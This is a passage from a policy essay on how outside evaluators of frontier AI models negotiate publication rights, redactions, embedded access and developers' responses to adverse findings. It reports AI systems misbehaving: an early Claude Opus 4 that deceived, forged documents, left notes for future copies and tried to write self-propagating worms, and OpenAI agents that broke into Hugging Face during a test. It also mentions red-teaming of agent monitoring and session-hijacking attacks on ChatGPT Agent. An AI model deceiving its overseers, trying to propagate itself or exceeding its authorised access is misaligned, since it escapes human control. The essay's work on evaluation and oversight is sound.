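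SecureBio withholds material if it is protected intellectual property or hazardous. It judges whether material is hazardous against a defined set of biology questions that models should refuse, or by consulting people in universities, civil society and government. Developers have no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio redacts something, it states in its report whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

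Under SecureBio's policy, the developer can propose corrections and point out secrets, but cannot forbid a report because it is unfavourable. This is close to what a good contract should contain, but it is only a statement of policy. If an evaluator with this policy signed the supplier wording that OpenAI published, OpenAI could refuse to approve a report, and the evaluator might breach the contract by explaining why the report had not appeared. An evaluator that wants to keep such a promise has to get it into the engagement agreement.

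### How METR's terms have changed

METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found in its earliest tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Its later reports describe the terms it worked under in unusual detail. Those terms have improved, though not in every respect.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025, a mutual non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR considered this reasonable because the material was so sensitive. It had an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to let Anthropic approve conclusions about safety. Anthropic made no changes to the text. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist asking it to confirm some of the assumptions behind METR's assessment. An informal understanding works well while the two sides are on good terms, but it gives the evaluator little to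 rely on in a dispute.

The written terms were harsher than that understanding suggests, at least by the following spring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in March that Anthropic could redact sensitive information and also had a general power to veto publication. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. It reported one change, which made a minor criticism less revealing about how the training of Claude Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. This matters because outsiders who know about a review can ask what happened to it if it never appears.

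The terms were the same for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, and this time Anthropic redacted nothing. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It is reassuring that Anthropic did not veto a fairly serious criticism in this case. But since METR still agreed with the main conclusion, the case is little evidence of how a developer would treat a finding that its model was unsafe. METR wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

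METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May 2026, went further because the four participating companies had no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could redact non-public information about themselves or have METR anonymise it. METR noted these redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

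The companies also had the right to leave silently, which can serve as a partial veto. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn before approving anything. Readers of the public report cannot tell whether another company joined the exercise and left.

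| Terms | Could the developer forbid publication? | What could it remove? | What do readers learn about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published wording, 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Anything it classed as confidential | The wording requires no marking |
| METR's review for Anthropic, October 2025 | An informal understanding limited the review to preventing leaks | Confidential information | METR reported that Anthropic changed nothing |
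| METR's reviews for Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Yes, through a general veto | Sensitive information | METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Non-public information about itself | METR noted only removals it judged highly relevant |
| SecureBio's stated policy | Not to hide unfavourable findings | It can identify business secrets for redaction | SecureBio indicates whether removals materially affect its conclusions |

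METR's 2026 reviews for Anthropic let METR disclose any redaction, but the company kept a veto. The arrangement for the *Frontier Risk Report*, also in 2026, removed the veto but left many redactions invisible. A good agreement would give the developer no veto and let the evaluator disclose any redaction.

Published terms of this kind are much more useful than a general statement that a company cooperated. METR lists its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face under the label "Partnership". The label shows that OpenAI was involved, but not who could remove text from the report or whether METR had to mark the gaps. These details are especially important after an incident, when a company may be worried about legal claims as well as its reputation. A month before the investigation, according to METR's *Updates*, METR had published proposals on how outside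 investigators should share their findings.

### Checking a developer's own redactions

In its reviews for Anthropic, METR also judged Anthropic's redactions to its own reports. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 gives two grounds for redacting text, that it might directly increase the risk of misuse or that it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic asked its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

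METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found five redactions, each marked with a footnote, and accepted all of them on balance. It objected that Anthropic had described one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and it thought Anthropic could publish part of another passage with little downside.

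These complaints are minor, but readers could not have made them because they could not see the missing passages. This kind of outside check puts almost no burden on the developer and makes redactions much easier to trust.

A review of redactions does not cover information that a developer never put in its report. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of information it had shared privately. The later report, on automated research, contained no redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. Because a report with no redactions can still withhold most of its evidence, the evaluator should list the kinds of non-public evidence that influenced its conclusions, as METR did in all three reviews.

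### A model publication clause

The following clause uses the timetable of the invented case, in which the evaluator delivers its draft at the end of day 20 and the developer plans to release the model at the end of day 30.

1. The developer has five business days to comment on the draft report. It may point out factual errors and request redactions. The evaluator decides whether to accept a correction and keeps control of its conclusions.
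2. The developer may request a redaction only to protect a trade secret, the security of its systems, or information that would help someone cause serious harm. It gives a written reason for each passage. It may not remove a result because the result is unfavourable.
3. If the evaluator disputes a redaction, an outside reviewer whom both sides named at the start decides within five business days. The evaluator may publish the rest of the report in the meantime.
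4. The published report marks every redaction and gives its category. The evaluator states whether the missing material changes the conclusion, or how serious or certain a reader would think the finding was.
5. The evaluator may publish without further permission once the five days have passed and the developer has released the model to any customer. If the developer does not release the model, the evaluator may publish 60 business days after delivering the draft, leaving out the model's name if necessary.
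6. If the evaluator believes that a danger is urgent, it must immediately tell a named executive and a named member of the board. It may also tell the government body named in this agreement. No duty of confidentiality prevents this, but the evaluator shares only what the recipient needs to understand and act on the warning.
7. Either side may disclose this clause. If the evaluation ends early, the evaluator may say that it began, when it ended and who ended it.

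### How each term can go wrong

A developer could send 200 objections on the last afternoon of the review period. Late or excessive comments should not extend the deadline, though the evaluator should still correct any real mistakes the developer points out. The evaluator can also misuse the deadline, by sending an unfinished draft and rewriting it after the developer has commented. If the evaluator adds a new factual claim, the developer should get another day or two to check it.

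Readers can look for the dates on which the developer received each draft. According to METR's May review, Anthropic received a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the final versions on 27 April. METR published the review on 8 May.

Factual review can also soften a report without anyone behaving badly. A developer may respond to a criticism by improving its document, and the evaluator then removes the criticism. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of them. The public gets a better document but cannot see what the developer would have published on its own. METR has since dealt with this well. In March it listed the issues it had removed, and in May METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one and advised readers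 to use the original.

The grounds for redaction are easy to stretch, since almost anything inside an AI company can pass for a trade secret. Written reasons make this harder, particularly if an outside reviewer may read them, but the developer will usually know more about the commercial value of a detail than anyone judging it. Evaluators can also stretch the grounds, for example by calling a passage too dangerous to publish because it reveals their own embarrassing error. A report is suspect if it gives only a general reason for all its redactions or leaves out its main number.

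The statement on whether redactions change the conclusion can be true and still mislead. Suppose the invented evaluator defeats a safeguard in three hours, and the developer removes the time as a security detail. Removing it doesn't change the conclusion that a skilled attacker can defeat the safeguard, but a reader who knows it took three hours will be far more worried than one who imagines three weeks. The model clause therefore requires the statement to cover seriousness and certainty as well. The evaluator could write "within one working day" without revealing the exact method.

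If reports are published by default, a developer's missed deadline might put instructions for causing harm online, so the right to publish should never cover hazardous details. A developer may also try to weaken a report's effect by publishing a favourable summary first. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that others cannot take its findings out of context. Readers who find only a paragraph about outside testing in a system card should check whether the evaluator has published anything under its own name.

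Under the model clause, a developer can still keep the report private for 60 business days by using the model only inside the company. That could be a long time if its staff rely on the model every day. A shorter limit would be better for the public, but earlier publication might reveal a product that competitors do not know about, and a developer could respond by refusing the evaluation. Sixty business days is a compromise, and other limits would be defensible.

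The right to disclose that an evaluation ended early is meant to deter a developer from inviting several evaluators and letting only the most lenient one finish. It works best if the evaluation is publicly known from the start, as METR's reviews for Anthropic could be. An evaluator can misuse this right by hinting at terrible findings after an unrelated dispute, so the evaluator should state that the evaluation ended early and when, without speculating.

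### Urgent warnings

The ordinary review is too slow for some hazards. If the hypothetical evaluator finds the hazard on day 28 and sends a draft that evening, the five-day review ends on day 33, three business days after the planned release. The developer's safety staff will presumably hear of the hazard immediately, but they may not be the ones who decide whether to launch.

A direct line to the board reaches people who can overrule a launch team, but it does not ensure that they will. Directors can be as keen on a release as anyone else, and a committee that meets once a quarter will be no help on day 28. So the agreement should name a person, not just a committee, and require a written reply within, say, one business day.

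An evaluator with an urgent finding should not have to wait for directors or trustees to ask about it, because a body with the authority to ask questions may not ask them. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, helps choose its board. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust can request an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 edition. The trust may have had good reasons, since Anthropic had arranged outside reviews of earlier reports itself.

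The model clause requires the evaluator to warn the board, so that an evaluator that may worry about losing its next contract can tell the developer it had no choice. The drawback is that some evaluators will protect themselves by warning too often, and a board that receives a warning every week will stop reading them. The agreement can reduce this by describing what counts as urgent, for example a credible route to mass casualties or a model acting outside its developer's control.

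Telling a government is a larger step, and the model clause leaves it to the evaluator's judgement. Officials might leak the information or lack the power to act on it. But without this option, a developer that ignored its evaluator and its own board would face no outside check before release. Whistleblower law may protect some warnings whatever the contract says, but the contract should make the permission explicit so that an evaluator with two days left doesn't need to consult a lawyer first.

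A published report should say whether the evaluator had a channel for warning the developer about hazards, and whether the evaluator used it. The evaluator can usually disclose that it sent a warning, and how long the developer took to answer, without revealing details of a hazard the developer has not yet fixed.

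## Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees, so they can follow a model during training instead of waiting for the developer to hand it over. When other evaluators warn the board late, it is usually because they received the model only a few weeks before release.

### What an embedded evaluator can see

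A test of one model covers only the version the developer supplies, and only while access lasts. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed whole companies, in an exercise it designed to repeat periodically whether or not a release was due, but it still relied heavily on information the companies chose to share. An evaluator embedded in a company can watch a model change during training, see how staff use it before release, and ask an engineer why a safeguard was weakened.

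In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic already publishes reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

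Internal access matters because some accidents happen before any release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own hacking evaluations, and an outside evaluator waiting for a release candidate would not have seen the break-in.

In the invented case, suppose an embedded evaluator notices the hazard 10 business days before the candidate is ready. The developer then finishes the 15-day repair on day 5 and releases the model on schedule, avoiding the $260 million delay. Some hazards can't be seen that early, because a model may gain a dangerous ability only at the end of training or when the developer gives it new tools.

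### From a three-week placement to a standing team

Anthropic first tried something similar on a small scale. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, a summary of METR's post, Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions and gave feedback throughout. Because the placement had a narrow subject and a fixed end, it was closer to a long external test than to permanent oversight.

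On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access, whatever its competitors did. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, but they have not said how much of that money Faculty will receive in fees. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources,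 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The Indian Express carried the story as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

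Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. To limit leaks, the team keeps its work from the rest of METR, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects. It can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public.

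Other evaluators get less. Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- The third, which METR has, adds employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once SecureBio finishes reviewing part of the August risk report. Starting a new evaluator on a small task is reasonable, but here the developer decides on the promotion just after reading the evaluator's findings, which gives the evaluator a reason to please the developer. A promotion could be worth more to SecureBio than many fees. Setting the criteria for promotion in advance, and limiting them to competence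 and security, would weaken this incentive.

Faculty's position is less clear. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, but said in October that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

The table shows what the companies appear to have disclosed about each arrangement.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | OpenAI's pledge |
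|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Payment | METR's own funds, under the plan announced in September | Anthropic pays | Undisclosed |
| Length | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though the planned investment covers five years | Undisclosed |
| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions | More limited than METR's | Evaluators control findings, OpenAI redacts confidential information |
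| Reporting line inside the company | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who can end it, and why | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The gaps in the last two rows matter most. An evaluator with excellent access and a right to publish may still hesitate to use either if the developer can end its placement at short notice.

OpenAI has since signed the four-month agreement with Apollo Research described earlier, but a project with an end date falls short of the ongoing access Altman endorsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the original commitment excellent but thinks neither company has fully kept it. He blames the cost and trouble of protecting intellectual property while outsiders are in the building. It is too early to judge the results. METR's list of posts up to 5 November includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August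 risk report, but nothing METR describes as the embedded team's work.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture helps sell the models that Faculty will evaluate. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The deal runs for three years at an undisclosed price (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity product that it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for a common business use, its colleagues at Accenture would have to explain the finding to their customers.

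NPR asked both companies about the partnership. Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, neither of which acknowledged the potential conflict.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. They wanted to exclude any organisation with "other significant commercial business" with a frontier developer. Accenture would probably fail this test, because a programme to train 30,000 people looks significant.

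Anthropic's own criteria are looser. In October it wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet these criteria, because a firm of its size could presumably survive without Claude. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a stricter rule for legislation that would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Accenture could not fill that role, but Anthropic could still use it as an additional evaluator.

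Accenture has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore depends less on Anthropic, since a customer who loses faith in Claude might buy OpenAI's models through Accenture instead. But a finding that AI agents in general are not ready for business use would threaten both partnerships. Faculty's incentive to soften a finding may therefore be strongest for hazards that affect the whole industry.

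Anthropic chose Accenture partly because it knows how businesses use AI, and that knowledge is hard to find among small non-profits. Accenture would also damage its reputation with thousands of customers if it vouched for a dangerous product. These are reasons to use Faculty for some tests, with a barrier between it and the sales business. Faculty's managers should not earn more when Claude sells well, nobody in sales should see a draft report, and Accenture should publish its yearly income from Anthropic. If the companies have already agreed on such a barrier, they do not seem to have announced it.

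### Earlier warnings and closer ties

Besides giving earlier warning, embedding makes an evaluator harder to mislead. A developer that sends documents to an outside reviewer can leave out a failed test, and the reviewer may never learn that the test took place. The developer would find it much harder to hide the failure from six embedded evaluators who use the staff's internal tools and can talk to whoever ran the test. Employees who know this may be less inclined to cut corners.

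The same closeness can make an evaluator reluctant to criticise. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk will go to staff drinks on Fridays, enjoy them, and almost become friends with the people they should criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which the evaluator gradually adopts the company's view of what is normal and acceptable.

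METR's team has not yet settled in, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have already questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but that does not resolve the concern about personal ties.

An embedded team also depends on its host for access to files and employees. It can read only what the company's systems allow, and the employees it talks to know that their manager may hear about the conversation. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion in October was to have lab employees observe embedded teams at work, in case they took secrets to a competitor. An observer might prevent some leaks, but few engineers would admit to a skipped safety check with one in the room. Logging which files the evaluators open would protect secrets almost as well and still let them talk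 to employees in private.

OpenAI's edits to the report on the Hugging Face attack suggest how a host company can influence evaluators' writing. The company changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same. The changes may have been ordinary editing, but a change of emphasis can affect how worried readers are by a report.

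Six people also cannot read everything that a frontier developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls the METR team a pilot. He expects it to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and to miss things as a result. His industry sells this kind of work, so he has some interest in larger teams, but his concern is sound given how small the team is.

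A developer could still present the arrangement as proof of safety. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection. A developer could truthfully say that outside experts had full access to its systems even if they spent the whole month on the wrong ones. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

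Embedding evaluators works best in combination with external tests. An embedded evaluator is well placed to discover whether a company follows its own rules, which outsiders can hardly check. But an external team can measure the same model's capabilities, so it could try to reproduce a worrying capability result that an embedded evaluator finds.

### Resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants

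Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. A regulator employs them, decides where they work and can act on what they find, and the bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes a report.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a similar system, stationing resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, normally at least two to a site. To keep inspectors objective, its rules limit each one to seven years at the same site. Plant owners pay much of the regulator's budget through compulsory fees, but they have no say in who inspects them, so the fees give them little influence over an individual inspector.

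Bank supervision shows that public employees can be captured by the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of large banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too readily to the banks and were afraid to speak up. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner on its team at Goldman Sachs. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit without a trial.

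This evidence is limited because Beim interviewed people after a crisis they had failed to prevent, and Segarra's account remains disputed. Neither case shows whether examiners based elsewhere would have been tougher, since supervisors can also defer to a bank from a distance. But Beim's report suggests that the pressure to be agreeable can come from an examiner's own employer as well as from the host bank.

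### What an embedding agreement should settle

**Appointment and removal.** Until a regulator or common fund can appoint embedded evaluators, the developer will choose the evaluation organisation, but it should not also choose the individuals. The organisation can propose its own team, and the developer can object to a person over security or a conflict of interest, but not over past criticism. The same grounds should apply to removal. If the developer suspects a leak, it may need to suspend someone's access within the hour. An arbitrator whom both sides named at the start should then decide within, say, 10 business days whether the suspension stands. The organisation could send a replacement in the meantime.

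**Early termination.** Embedding gives an evaluator more to lose. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case signs a contract for several years, and the value of its access rises from $3 million to $10 million, including $8 million in future fees. If a frank report raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, its expected cost is $2 million, eight times the $0.25 million cost of softening the report. The guarantee that cut the increase to 2 percentage points would reduce the expected cost to $0.2 million, only slightly less than the cost of softening.

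The agreement can widen the margin by requiring the developer to pay all remaining fees if it ends the placement for any reason other than a proven breach. The evaluator would then risk losing only $2 million, and frankness would remain the cheaper choice unless the chance of dismissal exceeded 12.5%. For an evaluator like METR that charges no fees, a long notice period with full access matters more than compensation.

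The evaluator's own organisation should set the embedded team's pay, judge its work and decide on promotions. The team also needs a named contact on the developer's board, because the managers it sees every day may be the people it has to criticise. The head of a launch should not be able to assign it tasks, because developers will often want help with urgent problems, and a team that spends its week fixing safeguards has no time to check them.

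A team of six evaluators could replace two members every eight months. Nobody would then stay longer than two years, and four people would always know the company's systems. The seven years an inspector can spend at a nuclear plant would be a poor model, since AI companies and their methods change much faster than reactors do. Rotation would also slow the work, because each newcomer needs time to learn whom to ask and where to look. Cooling-off periods should also apply to jobs with the host company.

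Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed a rule against embedding the same evaluators at two developers at once. This is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would quickly use up the few qualified ones. METR's internal separation protects secrets with fewer drawbacks.

**What the evaluator may tell outsiders.** The previous section's terms on publication and urgent warnings apply here too, but a standing team has no final report to trigger them. It should therefore publish on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, whether or not it has found anything. Otherwise, each report would look like an alarm, and the developer would have a reason to argue over its timing. The report should list what the team examined, what it asked to see and did not get, and whether anyone observed its interviews. Readers could then tell whether a team that found little had looked hard.

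The evaluator's right to disclose that its placement ended early should also cover a cut in its access. If the placement ends, the evaluator should keep the right to publish what it had already found, on the same terms as before. Otherwise, a developer that had given up its veto could still suppress a report by dismissing the people writing it.

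## What developers have done with adverse findings

A developer can leave a hazard unfixed even when the evaluator had good access, enough time and freedom to publish. Developers rarely announce that they have ignored a warning, so it is hard to know how often this happens. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure it in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study that Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026.

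### How the Belfer Center counted responses

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from these reports, then narrowed the list twice.

The researchers first kept only the adverse findings, which they defined as empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that pointed to a credible safety hazard, as described in developers' own public safety frameworks. Because the hazards come from those frameworks, a company can't easily dismiss the findings as matters the industry never promised to worry about. This left 211 findings, of which 179 also met preset criteria for significant risk.

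The researchers looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. They counted only specific mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that were proportionate to the finding. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly. The researchers found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

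Governments did little more. The researchers could document some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The best-known binding action of the period is the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It may not be the one the study counted, because the finding behind it came from researchers at Amazon, which is not a government institute, university or evaluation organisation.

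### What a missing response proves

The 86% of significant findings counted as unanswered may include some that developers acted on. A company may have repaired a flaw without telling anyone, or announced the repair without crediting the outsider who found the flaw, and either finding would count as unanswered. If developers had quietly repaired half of the 154 unanswered findings, about 57% of all significant findings would have led to a repair, and the study would still have reported 86%.

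Requiring attribution probably lowers the count substantially. System cards do not always name outside evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues found that reporting varies even between one developer's own publications. A company that leaves its evaluators unnamed will often fail the attribution test even if its engineers acted on the findings. The researchers still had a good reason to require attribution, because developers change their models constantly and nobody could otherwise tell a response to a finding from a change that would have happened anyway.

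A developer's silence about a finding is sometimes easier to excuse. The developer may already have replaced the model. If it released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't add a safeguard to the copies people already have. A problem that the developer fixed before the evaluator published its report may not have been counted, as with the issues that METR dropped from its 2025 review after Anthropic had dealt with them.

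Other omissions could make developers look better than they are, since a count of published reports leaves out whatever evaluators could not publish. In a two-day exercise in October 2024, run under a programme of the US standards agency NIST, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. Company representatives were present and could have acted on the results, but the report was never published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

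A silent repair may protect users as well as an announced one, but nobody outside the company can check it. The evaluator doesn't know whether its attack still works, customers can't tell which developers fixed their models' flaws, and other developers can't copy a repair they don't know about. Announcing a repair draws attention to the flaw and may invite legal claims, but a prompt repair is also good publicity. Silence is therefore only weak evidence that no repair was made. The 86% is best read as a measure of how often the public can't trace a serious finding to a repair.

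### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies could respond more consistently if they had formal mechanisms like those in the other sectors, covering access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

Aviation has most of these. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes that an aircraft maker cannot certify its own design, and that oversight continues for as long as the aircraft flies. Drug companies must also keep tracking side effects after approval, because trials miss some of them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that European law requires aviation safety incidents to be reported and authorities to exchange the reports.

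Investigators can sometimes secure follow-up without the power to give orders. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can only recommend changes. But when it addresses a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, and the board keeps a public record of whether the reply was acceptable. An AI evaluator's report has no such follow-up process unless the parties arrange one.

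*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* concedes that the comparison is imperfect. AI capabilities change quickly, and experts disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. This is a good reason not to copy another industry's pass marks, but a weaker reason not to copy how it follows up on findings, because a developer can respond to a finding and allow a retest even if it disagrees with the evaluator about how serious the problem was. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible for each, and the deadline. An engagement agreement could require the same.

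### A response and a verified response

The Belfer Center's study counted 25 cases in which a developer changed something in response to a finding and said so. Its definition of a response did not require verification, that is, for someone outside the company to have tested the changed model and found that the hazard was gone.

The difference matters because a developer may have fixed only the reported examples, or trained the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. The table covers five cases from 2025 and 2026 and shows who found the problem, who decided what to do, and whether anyone checked.

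| Case | Who found the problem | Who decided | What changed | Outside check of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research and Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic | Further training before release | None on Apollo's tests by the time of release |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | The US government's testing centre | OpenAI | Repairs to two security flaws | No published retest |
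| Four chatbots, 2026 | The US Government Accountability Office | Each developer | Developers described work on safeguards | No reported retest |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | The US Commerce Department | A new filter, after the model had gone offline | The US government's testing centre |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the planned release | None known |

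### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

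Anthropic published this advice and its reply in the system card. Its own staff had seen similar behaviour, which they attributed mostly to the early version's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users arrive. Anthropic also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." made it hard to judge the absolute level of risk. It still called the increase over the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

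While investigating, Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They doubted that this was the only cause and made several changes to the model's training. In one of their own tests, they asked the model to do things like help an app sell sham medical products. Early versions almost always complied, while the final version did so about as rarely as previous Claude models.

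Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice two days later. Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo had warned about, so it did not override its evaluator. The weakness is that, after repairing the model, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, as it admitted. It believed, from similar scenarios in its own automated audit, that the repaired model behaved roughly like others already in use.

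A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, liked the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final model. The complaint is fair because Apollo had already built the tests, so repeating them would have taken much less work than the original evaluation. A good result would also have given Anthropic far better evidence than its own belief. The commenter thought it much worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable steps against them. Anthropic would have avoided the complaint about Apollo if it had kept Apollo's advice out of the system card.

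The case also shows that the Belfer Center's definition is hard to apply. Anthropic published the finding and the repair in the same document but presented the repair as the result of its own investigation, so careful readers might disagree about whether this counts as an attributed response to Apollo.

### Repairs after government tests

Developers have quickly fixed some flaws found by government testers. In 2025, the American testing centre, then called CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. Testers who combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the model could take control of a session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

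The ChatGPT Agent flaw was close to an ordinary software bug. Engineers could reproduce the attack, change some code and confirm that the attack no longer worked. A tendency to deceive, as in Claude Opus 4, has no single cause that an engineer can quickly remove, and the developer may not know whether a repair worked until it has run many more tests. The speed of the ChatGPT Agent repair is therefore a poor guide to how developers handle findings about a model's behaviour.

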